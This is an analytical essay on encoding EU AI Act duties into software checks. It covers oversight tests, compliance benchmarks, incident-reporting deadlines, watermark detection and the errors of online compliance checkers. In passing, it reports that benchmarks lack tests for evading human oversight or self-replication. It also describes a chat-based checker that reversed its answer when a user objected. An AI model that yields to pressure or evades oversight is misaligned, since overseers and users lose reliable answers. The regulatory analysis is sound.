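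Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test oversight. One is for an auditor to use a checklist, with items such as whether someone has told the overseers about automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too much) and whether there is a stop button. This takes little work, and a program could do much of it from training records, but overseers can still have automation bias after being told about it.

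The alternative is an experiment with real overseers. An employer could slip 20 faulty rankings into the normal work and count how many the recruiters catch. If they catch 14, the result is 70%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be between about 46% and 88%. More trials would narrow the range, but they wouldn't establish whether 70% counts as effective. Experiments also need people trained in psychology or similar fields, and a result from a bank may not hold in a hospital. Langer and colleagues add that it is unclear how often to repeat the experiments, for example after a software update or a change of staff.

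Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its own was the best possible, while small firms don't know what to do. They suggest combining the methods, with an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer. Their position paper has no experiments of its own. They don't oppose automated checks in general, and they expect that standards and thresholds could work for documentation, cybersecurity and the accuracy of outputs.

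### Who gets to choose

At present the provider makes most of these choices. Smuha and Yeung call this "meta-regulation", in which the law sets broad goals and companies build their own controls to meet them. The provider knows its system best, but it also benefits from judging itself leniently. As evidence against self-assessment, Smuha and Yeung cite Larson and Jordan, who found that toy recalls over two years were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where manufacturers certify their own toys, than in the United States, which requires independent testing. The comparison is suggestive, but authorities that look harder for dangerous toys will also recall more of them.

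An outside assessor doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Smuha and Yeung recall the French company PIP, whose breast implants contained industrial silicone. About 40,000 women in France alone received them. A reputable German body had certified the implants. Under the procedure PIP had chosen, the certifier audited the company's quality management and didn't have to inspect the implants themselves.

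A standards committee could at least set the same number for everyone. Providers that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to meet the requirements it covers, so Smuha and Yeung expect most providers to follow it, which would make it binding in practice. They object that large companies dominate such committees, that most members are engineers with little knowledge of fundamental rights, and that neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto the result.

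It is also uncertain how many numerical limits the committees will set. EN 18286, on quality management, covers a company's processes, including who is responsible for what and how the company checks and records its work. There is no good public account of the numerical limits, if any, in the drafts for Articles 9 to 15. CENELEC's rules, which Smuha and Yeung quote, call for "objectively verifiable requirements and test methods", but process requirements can meet that description too, because an auditor can verify objectively that a provider chose an accuracy measure and wrote down its reasons. The same articles cover exam grading and gas supply, so a general standard will probably rely heavily on process requirements, which would still leave the provider to choose the number.

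The Commission could set numbers itself through common specifications. It is more accountable to the public than a committee of experts, but it would also struggle to find one figure that suits very different systems. Courts have the final say on the law, but they decide only the disputes that reach them, usually long after the system went on sale. Since the high-risk rules don't apply yet, a judgment on "appropriate" accuracy is probably years away.

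### COMPL-AI and the choices in a benchmark score

Researchers have no authority to decide what the Act means, but they were among the first to attach numbers to its requirements. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, turned the Act into a set of tests for large language models. They restated its rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models as 18 technical requirements, using properties that AI researchers already study, and sorted these under six ethical principles from the Act's recitals. Existing benchmarks can measure 12 of the 18.

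Each step involved choices, and some of the tests ended up a long way from the law:

| Provision | What COMPL-AI tests | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15, robustness | Whether performance holds up under misspellings, dialects and paraphrases, plus other consistency tests | How the finished system performs in its actual use |
| Article 13, interpretable output | Whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right | Whether a deployer can understand a particular output |
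| Article 50, disclosure | Whether the model denies being human in 74 scenarios | Whether the provider informs users some other way, such as a notice |
| Article 53, copyright | Whether the model reproduces text from certain copyrighted books | Whether the provider has the required copyright policy |

Guldimann and colleagues include no tests for the principle of human agency and oversight, because they decided that it concerns whole systems and not the models inside them. This is reasonable for a model benchmark, but it means that an "overall" score does not measure oversight.

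COMPL-AI derived a requirement of "corrigibility" for AI systems from the Act, but this seems to rest on a confusion. Article 7 uses "corrigible" in a much plainer sense. One factor in deciding whether to add a use to the high-risk list is how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome. For example, a company can reverse a loan rejection more easily than a crash. COMPL-AI left its requirement unscored because the term had no clear technical definition.

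Guldimann and colleagues tested 12 models, and overall scores ranged from 0.72 for the smallest Llama 2 model to 0.84 for GPT-4 Turbo. Smaller models scored poorly on robustness, and almost all the models scored poorly on fairness. Every model got the maximum score of 1 on protecting personal data, because the benchmark couldn't detect memorised data in any of them. Guldimann and colleagues call tests like this largely ineffective. Every model scored 0 on traceability, because none came with a built-in watermark.

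They combined the results with simple averages, reasoning that the Act does not rank its requirements. But an average lets a high score in one area make up for a low one in another, and under the Act good cybersecurity does not excuse a provider from examining its data for bias. The order of the models also depends on which scores are averaged. Yi-34B beats Mixtral by 0.75 to 0.74 across the principles but loses by 0.68 to 0.69 across the individual requirements. These differences are trivial, but a pass mark that fell between the two scores would pass one model and fail the other.

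COMPL-AI describes itself as unofficial and doesn't claim that a score proves compliance. It says it can't turn scores into verdicts until concrete standards exist. It does conclude that none of the models complied with the Act, but mainly because their developers had disclosed too little about training, which can be established without a benchmark.

*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) later concluded that public benchmarks were not enough on their own as evidence of compliance. It used a language model to compare 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities and tendencies that matter for the rules on general-purpose models, and found that none of the questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

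BNP Paribas nevertheless uses a dashboard that keeps COMPL-AI's requirements when its staff review language models before deployment. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes the dashboard, which relies on human reviewers or written declarations for requirements without a usable benchmark. The exception is environmental impact, for which it measures the energy each evaluation uses. In a small study, ten people, mostly research staff, took 30 seconds on average to answer a question about the results with the dashboard and 56 seconds with the raw files. Everyone used the two in the same order, so practice may explain some of the difference.

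VERA sorts scores into bands divided at 0.40 and 0.70. Quériaux and colleagues call these limits policy choices, not properties of the Act. VERA's main gauge gives 35% of the weight to resisting cyberattacks, 25% to avoiding toxic output, and 20% each to privacy and robustness. Nothing in the Act favours these weights over equal ones, but the choice can change a model's band. With COMPL-AI's 2024 scores for Mixtral, VERA's weights give about 0.69, just below the upper limit, while equal weights would give 0.74, just above it.

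### Declared numbers and enacted ones

Supporters of encoding can accept nearly all of this and reply that judgement without numbers is worse. As Paul and Nandy argue, an authority can challenge a declared threshold more easily than an auditor's unstated one. Experts left to their own judgement also disagree, as the lawyers' scores in AIReg-Bench showed.

VERA offers some practical support for this reply. Its developers first wrote the requirements and weights into the program's code, so they had to release a new version each time someone disputed a weight. They then moved these choices into separate files that the bank can change, and VERA now records the weights with each run. People did argue about the weights once they could see them, but they were all employees of the bank. Declaring a threshold does little to help a job applicant who never sees it or an authority that never asks for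 it.

The second reply is that legislators often set numbers, such as speed limits and voting ages. The AI Act has several, including the six-month minimum for keeping logs. Even Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum work. Software can count the confirmations, but it can't detect whether the second person actually checked the match.

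Smuha and Yeung show that a threshold set in law can be a poor one. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations. They call this threshold rather arbitrary, because models below it can pose such risks too. But the threshold only creates a presumption. A provider whose model exceeds it can argue that the model does not belong in the category, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself.

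This seems the best answer to Hildebrandt. If a number is used only to decide who has to justify themselves, the meaning of the law stays open, and firms can still use the number to gauge their legal position. Providers could treat their own thresholds the same way, so that a failed check stops a release until someone gives reasons, and a passed check can still be questioned. This doesn't settle who should choose the number, and the sceptics have the stronger argument on that point as long as providers set their own.

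Experiments could settle some of the dispute. Researchers could give the same CV sorter to ten teams of lawyers and engineers and ask each to choose an accuracy measure, the groups to compare and a minimum score. If the teams chose similar values, writing the number down would lose little. If their choices varied as widely as some of the scores in AIReg-Bench, a verdict would depend mostly on who had set the threshold. Researchers could also test whether teams that do well on an oversight checklist catch more planted errors. From December 2027, there should also be records of how often authorities and courts reject a provider's declared threshold. No experiment can establish how much risk a job applicant should have to accept for an employer's convenience, or who has the right to decide that.

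## Which obligations can be encoded

The dispute over who should choose a threshold arises only where the AI Act leaves one open. Some duties already contain a number, such as the six months for keeping logs, and others require only that a document exist. Sorting the duties this way requires going through the Act clause by clause. Researchers at the University of Bologna and Swansea University have used a language model for the first step, finding the duties.

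### What the Bologna counts include

*Lost in EU Regulation?* (Dal Pont, Galli and colleagues, 2025) and *Approaching the AI Act... with AI* (Galli, Dal Pont and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same procedure. A keyword search picked out the sentences of the Act that contain "shall", "must" or a similar expression. Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, then classified each sentence by whether it imposed a duty. If it did, the model extracted who owed the duty, what they had to do, who benefited and under which conditions it applied.

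The search found 729 sentences. The model classified 603 of them as obligations and 31 as prohibitions. Most of the other 95 create a body or a legal status. Some of the 634 obligation and prohibition sentences contain several duties, and the model extracted 862 duties from them in total.

Legal experts checked small samples of the model's classifications and found that it had classified 86% of 30 sentences from the Act correctly in the first study and 93% of 60 in the second. Part of the rise probably comes from the scoring, because the first study counted every disagreement between two experts as an error, while the second let another expert decide. With only 60 sentences, the true accuracy in the second study could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 97%. Nobody measured how many duties the keyword search missed, although Galli and colleagues compared some provisions with the French and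 German versions and found no substantial gaps.

The experts' agreement on whether the model had classified a sentence correctly was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29. Galli and colleagues conclude that telling a duty from other legal statements is inherently subjective. It may be, but alpha also falls when nearly all the verdicts are the same. The model identified who owes the duty correctly more than 99% of the time, yet alpha for that question was −0.01. With verdicts that uniform, a few disagreements are enough to produce such a low value.

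The counts are most useful for showing who owes the duties. These are the figures for the 20 most frequent addressees:

| Who owes the duty | Duties |
|---|---|
| European Commission | 146 |
| Other authorities, institutions and assessment bodies | 267 |
| Providers | 125 |
| Importers, distributors and authorised representatives | 39 |
| Deployers | 20 |

(The abstract gives 136 for the Commission, and the paper does not explain the difference.) Companies and others that build, sell or use AI owe 184 of these 597 duties, or about 31%. No check on an AI system or its provider can cover the rest, though some would be easy to encode. Article 73, for example, required the Commission to issue guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September, so a program comparing two dates would have reported a breach.

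Only 108 of the 862 duties require something to have a certain property, such as resilience. The other 754 require someone to act, most often to inform, ensure or provide. Tests run on a model can therefore cover only a small part of the Act. For most duties, a program would have to examine filings, messages and other records of what people did.

A count of duties is a poor measure of the work they involve. The requirement that importers put their name on a system or its packaging counts as much as the requirement of appropriate accuracy. The Bologna output is also closer to an index than to an encoding. An encoder needs time limits and the "and" and "or" between conditions, but the model did not extract either as separate elements. It also worked from the 2024 text, which the Digital Omnibus has since changed.

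It can be hard even to tell who owes a duty. Article 14 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the risks, without specifying who is responsible. Dal Pont and colleagues suggest that the duty most naturally falls on the deployer. But Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting Article 14's requirements, even if the deployer has to carry out some of the measures. A program that followed their suggestion would assign the CV-sorting firm's duty to the bank.

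### Four groups of duties

What a program needs from people before it can return a verdict is a better basis for sorting than the number of sentences. On that basis, the main duties fall into four groups:

| Group | Provision | What software can decide | What people must still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and deadlines | Article 51 | Whether training took more than 10^25 operations | Which computation counts |
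| | Article 73 | Whether a report arrived within 2, 10 or 15 days | Whether the incident was serious, and when the provider knew |
| | Articles 18, 19 and 26 | Whether documents last ten years and logs six months | Whether the logs' purpose calls for longer |
| | Article 14(5) | Whether two people confirmed a biometric match | Whether each of them really checked it |
| Presence and format | Article 49 | Whether a system is in the register | Whether it had to be, and whether the entry is true |
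| | Article 11, Annex IV | Whether the technical documentation has every section | Whether the content is adequate |
| | Article 50(2) | Whether synthetic output carries a readable mark | Whether an exception applies, and what is feasible |
| | Article 53 | Whether a training summary exists and a crawler obeyed opt-outs | Whether the summary is detailed enough |
| Checkable through a proxy | Article 10 | Group shares, error rates, missing values | Whether the data are sufficiently representative |
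| | Article 12 | Whether the system logs chosen events | Which events are relevant |
| | Article 15 | Accuracy and resistance to chosen attacks | What level is appropriate |
| Evaluation | Article 5 | Whether police requested an authorisation in time | Whether a practice is manipulative or exploitative |
| | Article 9 | Whether test thresholds predate the tests | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
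| | Article 14, other than 14(5) | Whether a stop button works | Whether oversight is effective |
| | Article 27 | Whether an impact assessment covers the listed topics | Whether it is right about the people affected |

Article 14 appears twice because its two-person rule specifies a number and the rest of the article does not. Many other articles also contain clauses from more than one group, so an encoder should classify each clause separately. Every row has an entry in the last column. The open questions are mostly about facts and scope for the first two groups, and about the standard itself for the last two.

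### Numbers that need a definition

The threshold for systemic risk in Article 51, 10^25 training operations, looks like the easiest rule in the Act to encode. Developers usually estimate a model's total from its size. For each token of training text, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when training corrects it:

```
training operations = 6 x parameters x training tokens

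    6 x 100 billion x 16 trillion    = 9.6 x 10^24     below the threshold
    plus 0.5 x 10^24 for synthetic
    training data                    = 1.01 x 10^25    above it
```

The sum includes the second line because a recital of the Act counts computation used to generate synthetic data and to fine-tune the model, as well as the main training run. An encoder who used only the usual formula would wrongly place this model below the threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that the model will cross it, which can happen before training ends.

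Article 18 requires a provider to keep the technical documentation and certain other records for ten years after the system goes on the market. If the CV-sorting firm starts selling its software on 10 January 2028, no program can confirm before January 2038 that the firm has complied. Until then, a program can check that the files exist and that the storage system blocks their deletion until the ten years are up. The Act doesn't require such a lock, but it is better evidence than an unenforced retention policy.

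### Documents, disclosures and opt-outs

Annex IV lists nine subjects that the technical documentation must cover, including why the chosen performance metrics suit the system. A program can confirm that this section contains text, but a sentence saying that the metrics are suitable, without explaining why, would pass.

The chatbot disclosure duty in Article 50(1) also covers AI agents, but it does not apply where it is obvious that people are dealing with AI. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act — Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content (Article 50)* (2026), the Commission's guidelines state that an AI agent should disclose that it is artificial and for whom it is acting, at every new interaction and at key steps such as an authorisation. An engine that monitors an agent's actions could block a first message that lacks the disclosure. The exception for obvious cases depends on what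 a reasonably observant person would notice, so a cautious encoder would omit it and always require disclosure.

The training summary under Article 53 has to be sufficiently detailed, which the Commission's template largely turns into a question of format. Providers of general-purpose models also need a policy for complying with copyright law, including the opt-outs in a 2019 EU directive. That directive generally lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightholder has reserved the right, and for online content the reservation can be machine-readable. The usual method is a file called robots.txt at the top level of a website:

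```
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /
```

This tells the crawler ExampleBot not to fetch any page on the site. If the provider stores each site's robots.txt along with its crawling log, a program can look for pages the crawler fetched despite the block. The check is precise, but it covers addresses, not works. If a newspaper blocks the crawler and another site reposts its articles without a block, the crawler can collect them there and still pass the check. The file also sets rules by crawler, not by use, so a publisher that accepts search engines but refuses AI training has to know what each crawler is for.

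Language models can now read a sentence such as "No AI training" in a site's terms of use, so lawyers have to decide whether it counts as machine-readable. Article 53 requires a policy, so ignoring a single opt-out file does not necessarily breach it, though it may infringe copyright.

### Checkable clauses in articles that need judgement

The proxies for Articles 10 and 15 depend on contested choices of groups, measures and pass marks. Article 12 is easier to encode for remote biometric identification because it lists the minimum contents of the log: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A program can check for these fields without further interpretation. For a CV sorter, the article requires only logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system, so someone has to decide which events to log.

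The Omnibus also moved Article 10(5), the rule on using sensitive personal data to detect bias, to a new Article 4a. An encoding that still cites the old paragraph will lead a reviewer to the wrong provision.

Article 9 requires providers to test a system against metrics and thresholds that they defined beforehand. Deciding whether those thresholds are appropriate requires judgement, but a program can check that they were set before the test. If the CV-sorting firm keeps its thresholds under version control, the program can compare the date of the last change with the date of the test. This would catch a firm that set its pass mark at 0.85 after seeing a score of 0.86.

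Article 5 also contains a deadline that a program can check. Police may use live facial recognition only for certain aims and generally need prior authorisation, but in an emergency they may start without it and must request it within 24 hours. The new ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent is harder to check. A filter can estimate whether an image is sexual and resembles a real person, but the image does not show whether that person consented.

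Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The bank in the running example doesn't need an assessment for its CV sorter but needs one for software that scores individual borrowers. A program can apply these rules and check that the assessment covers the six required topics, which include who is affected, what harm they face and what happens if the harm occurs, but it can't check whether the bank has overlooked an affected group.

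### The incident deadline in full

Article 73 is a good test of the first group because it has three explicit deadlines. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authority of the member state where it happened. In the layout of the toy rule on logs, the text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page becomes:

```
WHOM IT BINDS      x is the provider of system s, or
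                   x is its deployer and cannot reach the provider

WHEN IT APPLIES    s is high-risk and on the EU market,
                   incident i is serious,
                   and no other reporting rule replaces this one for i

WHAT MUST HOLD     date of first report <= date of awareness + limit

                   limit = 2 days    if i is a widespread infringement or
                                     a serious and irreversible disruption
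                                     of critical infrastructure
                           10 days   if a person died
                           15 days   otherwise
                   if both 2 and 10 apply, use 2

FACTS TO SUPPLY    role of x; risk class of s; seriousness and kind of i;
                   other reporting rules that bind x;
                   date of awareness; date of first report
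```

The line about both limits is an interpretation, because the two-day and ten-day rules each override the general 15-day limit but neither overrides the other. If a failure in the gas supply kills someone, a report within two days satisfies both. The program also needs a third result besides pass and breach, because a provider that has not yet reported on day five is still within a 15-day limit.

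Simply adding days to a date can give the wrong deadline, because a 1971 EU regulation sets rules for counting periods in EU law. The day of the event does not count, a period that would end on a weekend or holiday runs to the end of the next working day, and any period of two days or more must include at least two working days. If a provider has two days to act after learning of a disruption on a Friday, it therefore seems to have until the end of Tuesday, rather than Sunday.

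The encoding omits the requirement that the provider report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The 15 days are only the outer limit. A firm that established the link on day three and reported on day 14 would satisfy the formula but probably breach the article. Because "immediately" has no fixed number of days, the program can prove that a report missed the 15-day limit but can't prove that the provider reported immediately.

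The two most important inputs have to come from people. One is whether the incident was serious. The definition, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
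- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

For a CV sorter, the third is the most likely, and establishing it requires deciding whether its results amount to unlawful discrimination. Monitoring software can flag when fewer women reach the shortlist, but it can't make that legal judgment.

The other input is the date the provider became aware. Suppose a recruiter at the bank tells the firm's support desk in writing on 1 March 2028 that hardly any women are being shortlisted. On 8 March an analyst confirms the pattern, and on 22 March the firm's lawyers conclude that it is discriminatory. The firm reports on 30 March.

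| Moment of awareness | Last day to report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, the complaint | 16 March | 14 days late |
| 8 March, the analysis | 23 March | 7 days late |
| 22 March, the legal conclusion | 6 April | In time |

A program would calculate each row correctly, but deciding which row applies is the legal question. Under the third reading, a firm would benefit from consulting its lawyers slowly. The kind of incident can also change the result. If the firm had sold the same faulty sorter in several member states, the incident might be a widespread infringement with a two-day limit, in which case the report would be late under all three readings.

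Guidance can turn some of these questions into numerical tests. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, written about the Commission's consultation, explains that a deployer counts as unable to reach the provider if it gets no answer within 24 hours. A program can check that limit, although the Act doesn't specify it.

The draft also affects which time limits apply. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* reports that sectors with equivalent reporting duties, such as critical infrastructure under EU cybersecurity law, would have to report only fundamental rights violations under Article 73. The two-day limit might then seldom apply to infrastructure failures, even though they are listed under it.

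Two further clauses affect anyone who automates the process. The provider may file an incomplete first report and complete it later, but the article sets no date for the complete version, so a firm could pass the check by sending an almost empty form on day two. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider also may not conduct an investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Marino and Lane's Mechanic, which makes automatic repairs, could alter the system in this way. An encoder can prevent this with a rule that bars the Mechanic from altering a system with an open incident until the provider has informed the authorities.

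### What a marking detector can verify

The marking duty in Article 50(2) covers synthetic audio, images, video and text. Unlike the high-risk rules, it already applies, even to older systems, so the marketing generator that Paul and Nandy audited probably falls under it.

```
WHOM IT BINDS      x is the provider of generative system s

WHEN IT APPLIES    today is on or after the start date for s,
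                   output o is synthetic audio, image, video or text,
                   and no exception covers o

WHAT MUST HOLD     1. o carries a machine-readable mark
                   2. a detector identifies o as generated or manipulated
                   3. the method is effective, interoperable, robust and
                      reliable, as far as technically feasible

FACTS TO SUPPLY    start date for s; type of o; function that produced o;
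                   detector result; test results for the method;
                   cost and state of the art
```

The first two conditions are more concrete for companies that sign the voluntary code. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, specify which marks an output needs:

| Output | Signed metadata | Invisible watermark |
|---|---|---|
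| Audio, images, video, and text in a file that can hold metadata | Yes | Yes |
| Free-form text longer than 200 tokens | No | Yes |
| Very short free-form text | No | No |

A closed physical product whose output cannot leave it needs only one kind of mark. Signatories may use other techniques if they can prove these work at least as well.

Signed metadata is best suited to automated checking. The generator adds a record to the file that the content comes from AI, then signs the record with a secret key. A detector checks the signature against a public certificate, and the check fails if anyone has altered the record. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, concludes that only C2PA, an open standard for signed records of a file's origin, meets the code's criteria, although the code does not name it. The check is weaker for a model that runs on a user's own computer, where the key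 cannot stay secret, and the code allows for this.

Metadata disappears when someone takes a screenshot, which is why the code adds a watermark in the content itself. Detecting a watermark is a statistical test. In one common design for text, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves at every step, and the generator slightly favours one half. Human writers, who don't know the key, pick favoured tokens about half the time. The detector counts them:

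```
z = (favoured tokens - n/2) / sqrt(n/4)

tokens (n)   favoured     z      human texts that score as high
    30          18       1.1     about 18 in 100
   200         120       2.8     about 3 in 1,000
 1,000         600       6.3     fewer than 1 in a billion
```

The share of favoured tokens is 60% in every row, but only the long text gives near certainty. This helps explain why the code exempts very short texts and states that watermarks may be less reliable in texts a little over 200 tokens. The 200-token limit is also inexact because models divide text into tokens differently, so a product description could have 190 tokens by one count and 210 by another.

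Marking is easier to test on pictures a provider generates itself than on pictures of unknown origin. An unmarked picture found online may have come from a camera or another generator, or someone may have removed its mark. But a provider that generates 1,000 pictures knows that all of them are synthetic, so each one the detector misses is a failure. The provider can then crop, compress or otherwise alter the pictures and count how many marks survive.

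Outsiders can repeat such tests only if they have the detector. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) reports that providers should offer detection tools to users, authorities, researchers and the media, among others. For free-form text, however, the code lets providers restrict access to verified experts.

The third condition cannot be fully encoded. Suppose 62% of a provider's text watermarks survive paraphrasing. The Act sets no minimum, and it requires robustness only as far as "technically feasible", taking account of the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. A program can report the 62%, but to decide whether that is enough, someone has to know what rival methods achieve and what they cost. Until recognised benchmarks exist, the code of practice lets signatories rely on their own documented tests, which authorities may review.

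Article 50's duty to mark AI-generated content does not cover systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* also excludes source code (most of which a program can recognise), short sequences of characters, and output that only machines will process.

The marking rule is harder to encode for editing, because the same photo tool may sharpen a face and replace the background. The provider could classify each function once, perhaps treating sharpening as exempt and background replacement as not, and let the software mark the output accordingly. This works when each function has its own button, but not when the user types "make this better" into a text box, since the result may be a corrected comma or a new paragraph. Marking everything would avoid the problem,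 but it would also label some human work as AI-manipulated.

Deployers must label deepfakes and some published texts in a way that people can perceive, so an invisible mark is not enough. Texts that have had human review or editorial control need no label. According to the European Commission, a spelling check does not count as review. A record that an editor clicked "approve" therefore doesn't show whether the editor reviewed the text or only checked its spelling.

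### Sixty-six ways to verify a high-risk system

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) divides the duties for high-risk systems into 11 requirements and 48 sub-requirements, then assigns 66 verification activities to them. Each activity is either a control, which examines documents, procedures and safeguards, or a test, which measures how something behaves. Each also has one or more targets: the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product. The paper labels 53 activities as controls and 13 as tests.

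That ratio fits the Bologna finding that most duties require somebody to act. Four fifths of the checks are controls, but software can perform some of them. Among the controls, a program can verify in seconds that a provider keeps dataset versions, but no program can settle whether a system's design aligns with fundamental rights. Tests can also leave room for judgement. One checks whether the provider applies fairness metrics to protected groups, but not whether the results are good enough.

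The two classifications differ most on human oversight. Buscemi and colleagues assign it seven controls and no tests, although one of the controls is whether an operator can take over at any time, which someone could test by trying it. The experiments with planted errors that Langer and colleagues describe would also be tests. Both classifications treat robustness as something to measure.

The mapping omits most of the details of the duties that are easiest to encode. It includes "compliant incident reporting" but not the deadlines of 2, 10 or 15 days, and policies on retention and deletion but not the periods of ten years or six months. It also cites Article 18, which concerns documentation, for the duty to keep logs, although the provider's duty is in Article 19. A program needs these numbers, so anyone encoding the duties from the mapping would have to look up every one in the Act. Buscemi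 and colleagues may have left such details out on purpose, because they wanted a common structure that different sectors could extend.

The mapping also includes activities that the Act does not require. To make the duties concrete, Buscemi and colleagues draw on data protection law, international standards, an auditors' manual and a UNESCO recommendation. From these sources they add a user's ability to switch AI functions on and off, an independent ethics committee and the tracking of energy use. These may be good practice, but the Act does not impose them as general duties on providers of high-risk systems, so a release gate that enforced all 66 activities would block lawful systems.

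Buscemi and colleagues illustrate the mapping with software that detects cyberattacks on the internal networks of Scania's vehicles. The example shows that a check can be unrelated to the duty it is meant to test. Under fairness and non-discrimination, the entry on data bias records that the developers balanced the types of attack in the dataset. This makes sense for an attack detector, but it has nothing to do with discrimination between people.

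A more basic problem with the example is that Articles 9 to 15 probably do not apply directly to the software. Buscemi and colleagues apply them because they treat the software as high-risk, partly because it is a safety component. But EU vehicle approval law is in Section B of Annex I. Under Article 2(2), as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, only a few of the Act's provisions apply to systems that are high-risk because of a law in that section, and Articles 9 to 15 are not among them. Those requirements would apply to Scania only through future vehicle rules, unless the software is also high-risk under Annex III, which seems doubtful for a component inside a single vehicle.

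## Whether a passed check shows compliance

If Scania's attack detector passed all 66 checks, many of those passes would concern duties it probably doesn't have. A pass can mislead even when the program tests the right articles. Suppose the release gate at the CV-sorting firm reports in March 2028 that the latest version meets every encoded requirement. The encoder may have misread an article, the firm may have entered test results from an older version, or legislators may have amended the Act since the encoded rules were last updated. Even if none of this has happened, an authority inspecting the firm doesn't have to accept the result.

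### Errors in online compliance checkers

Free online tools provide the best evidence of how encoded rules go wrong in practice. The user describes an AI system, and the tool reports what the Act requires. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, collected 45 of these tools and chose 12 that were public and popular, performed an actual assessment, and used the final text of the Act. Eight are questionnaires, two work by chat, and two, including COMPL-AI, analyse documents or benchmark results. The European Commission runs one of the questionnaires. Another, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

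They wrote six scenarios: emotion recognition at work, CV screening, a shop's chatbot, a general-purpose model, a spam filter and a model used only for research. They then filled in all eight questionnaires for each scenario, which gave them 48 reports.

Tao and colleagues do not report how often the classifications were correct. They did not set a legally correct answer for every report, because the answer can depend on details and exceptions. But each scenario has an expected category, such as "prohibited" for emotion recognition at work, and the 48 reports are public, so a reader could count how many match.

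Compliance checkers have given wrong results in individual cases. In the TÜV Risk Navigator, selecting "real-time biometric identification" led to a prohibited result, although the ban in Article 5 covers only law enforcement in public places. A private company using the technology on its own premises had to falsely select "none of the practices mentioned" to avoid this result and continue. A custom version of ChatGPT wrongly classed a system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o but correctly classed it as high-risk on GPT-5. In another conversation, a chat-based checker corrected its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected, but a checker that changes its answers in response to objections may also abandon correct ones.

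All three errors made the law look stricter than it is. They don't show how often a tool clears a system that it shouldn't. False reassurance is more likely to come from what the tools leave out:

| Provisions | Tools that cover them, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5), high-risk classification (Article 6) | 10 each |
| Transparency (Article 50), systemic-risk classification (Article 51) | 9 each |
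| Provider duties (Article 16) | 6 |
| Deployer duties (Article 26) | 5 |
| Risk management, data, documentation, instructions, oversight (Articles 9, 10, 11, 13, 14) | 5 each |
| Logging (Article 12), accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | 4 each |
| Impact assessment (Article 27), registration (Article 49) | 3 each |

Even these counts overstate coverage, since the two chat-based tools can discuss most articles on request. Six of the questionnaires adapt their questions to earlier answers, and none of the six covers any of Articles 9 to 15. The CV-sorting firm could learn from them that its software is high-risk, but not whether its data or logs are good enough. Only four of the eight questionnaires produced reports that identified the user as a provider or a deployer, so a bank could easily receive a list of the software firm's duties.

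The reports are also vague. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a word that signals uncertainty or a condition, compared with 13% to 23% in two collections of mostly scientific text. Some of this hedging is appropriate because the law contains many conditions. The tool with the highest rate, 92%, wrote reports of only about three sentences each, so its figure is based on about 20 sentences.

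Tao and colleagues found 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "need", and 168 of them (76%) did not tell the user what to do. Most of the 168 still stated a duty. If a statement like "you must have a risk management system" counts as guidance, the share without guidance falls to 15%. Such a statement is useful to a firm that had never heard of the duty, but it does not help the engineer who has to fulfil it.

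The study has other limits. Its scenarios are mostly textbook cases, and it has only one report from each tool for each scenario. The researchers answered the questions from prepared fact sheets, but real users may misunderstand terms or not know the answers. The researchers began inspecting the tools in September 2025, and the tools may have changed since the inspection.

Tao and colleagues recommend that regulators include machine-checkable examples in their guidance, which seems the most practical remedy for encoding errors. If the Commission published 200 short cases with the right answers, every developer could run them overnight. A single case about a private company's live facial recognition would have exposed the TÜV error.

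### Documents and the systems they describe

A correct rule still gives a wrong answer if someone enters false facts. Tao and colleagues saw no sign that any of the 12 tools checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. A program that reads technical documentation is better, but it still examines only what the provider wrote. Suppose the CV-sorting firm writes in its file that the software performs equally well for men and women. The bank can rely on that statement only if someone tested the version the bank now uses and reported the result honestly. A program that checks whether the file has a section on bias can't confirm that this happened.

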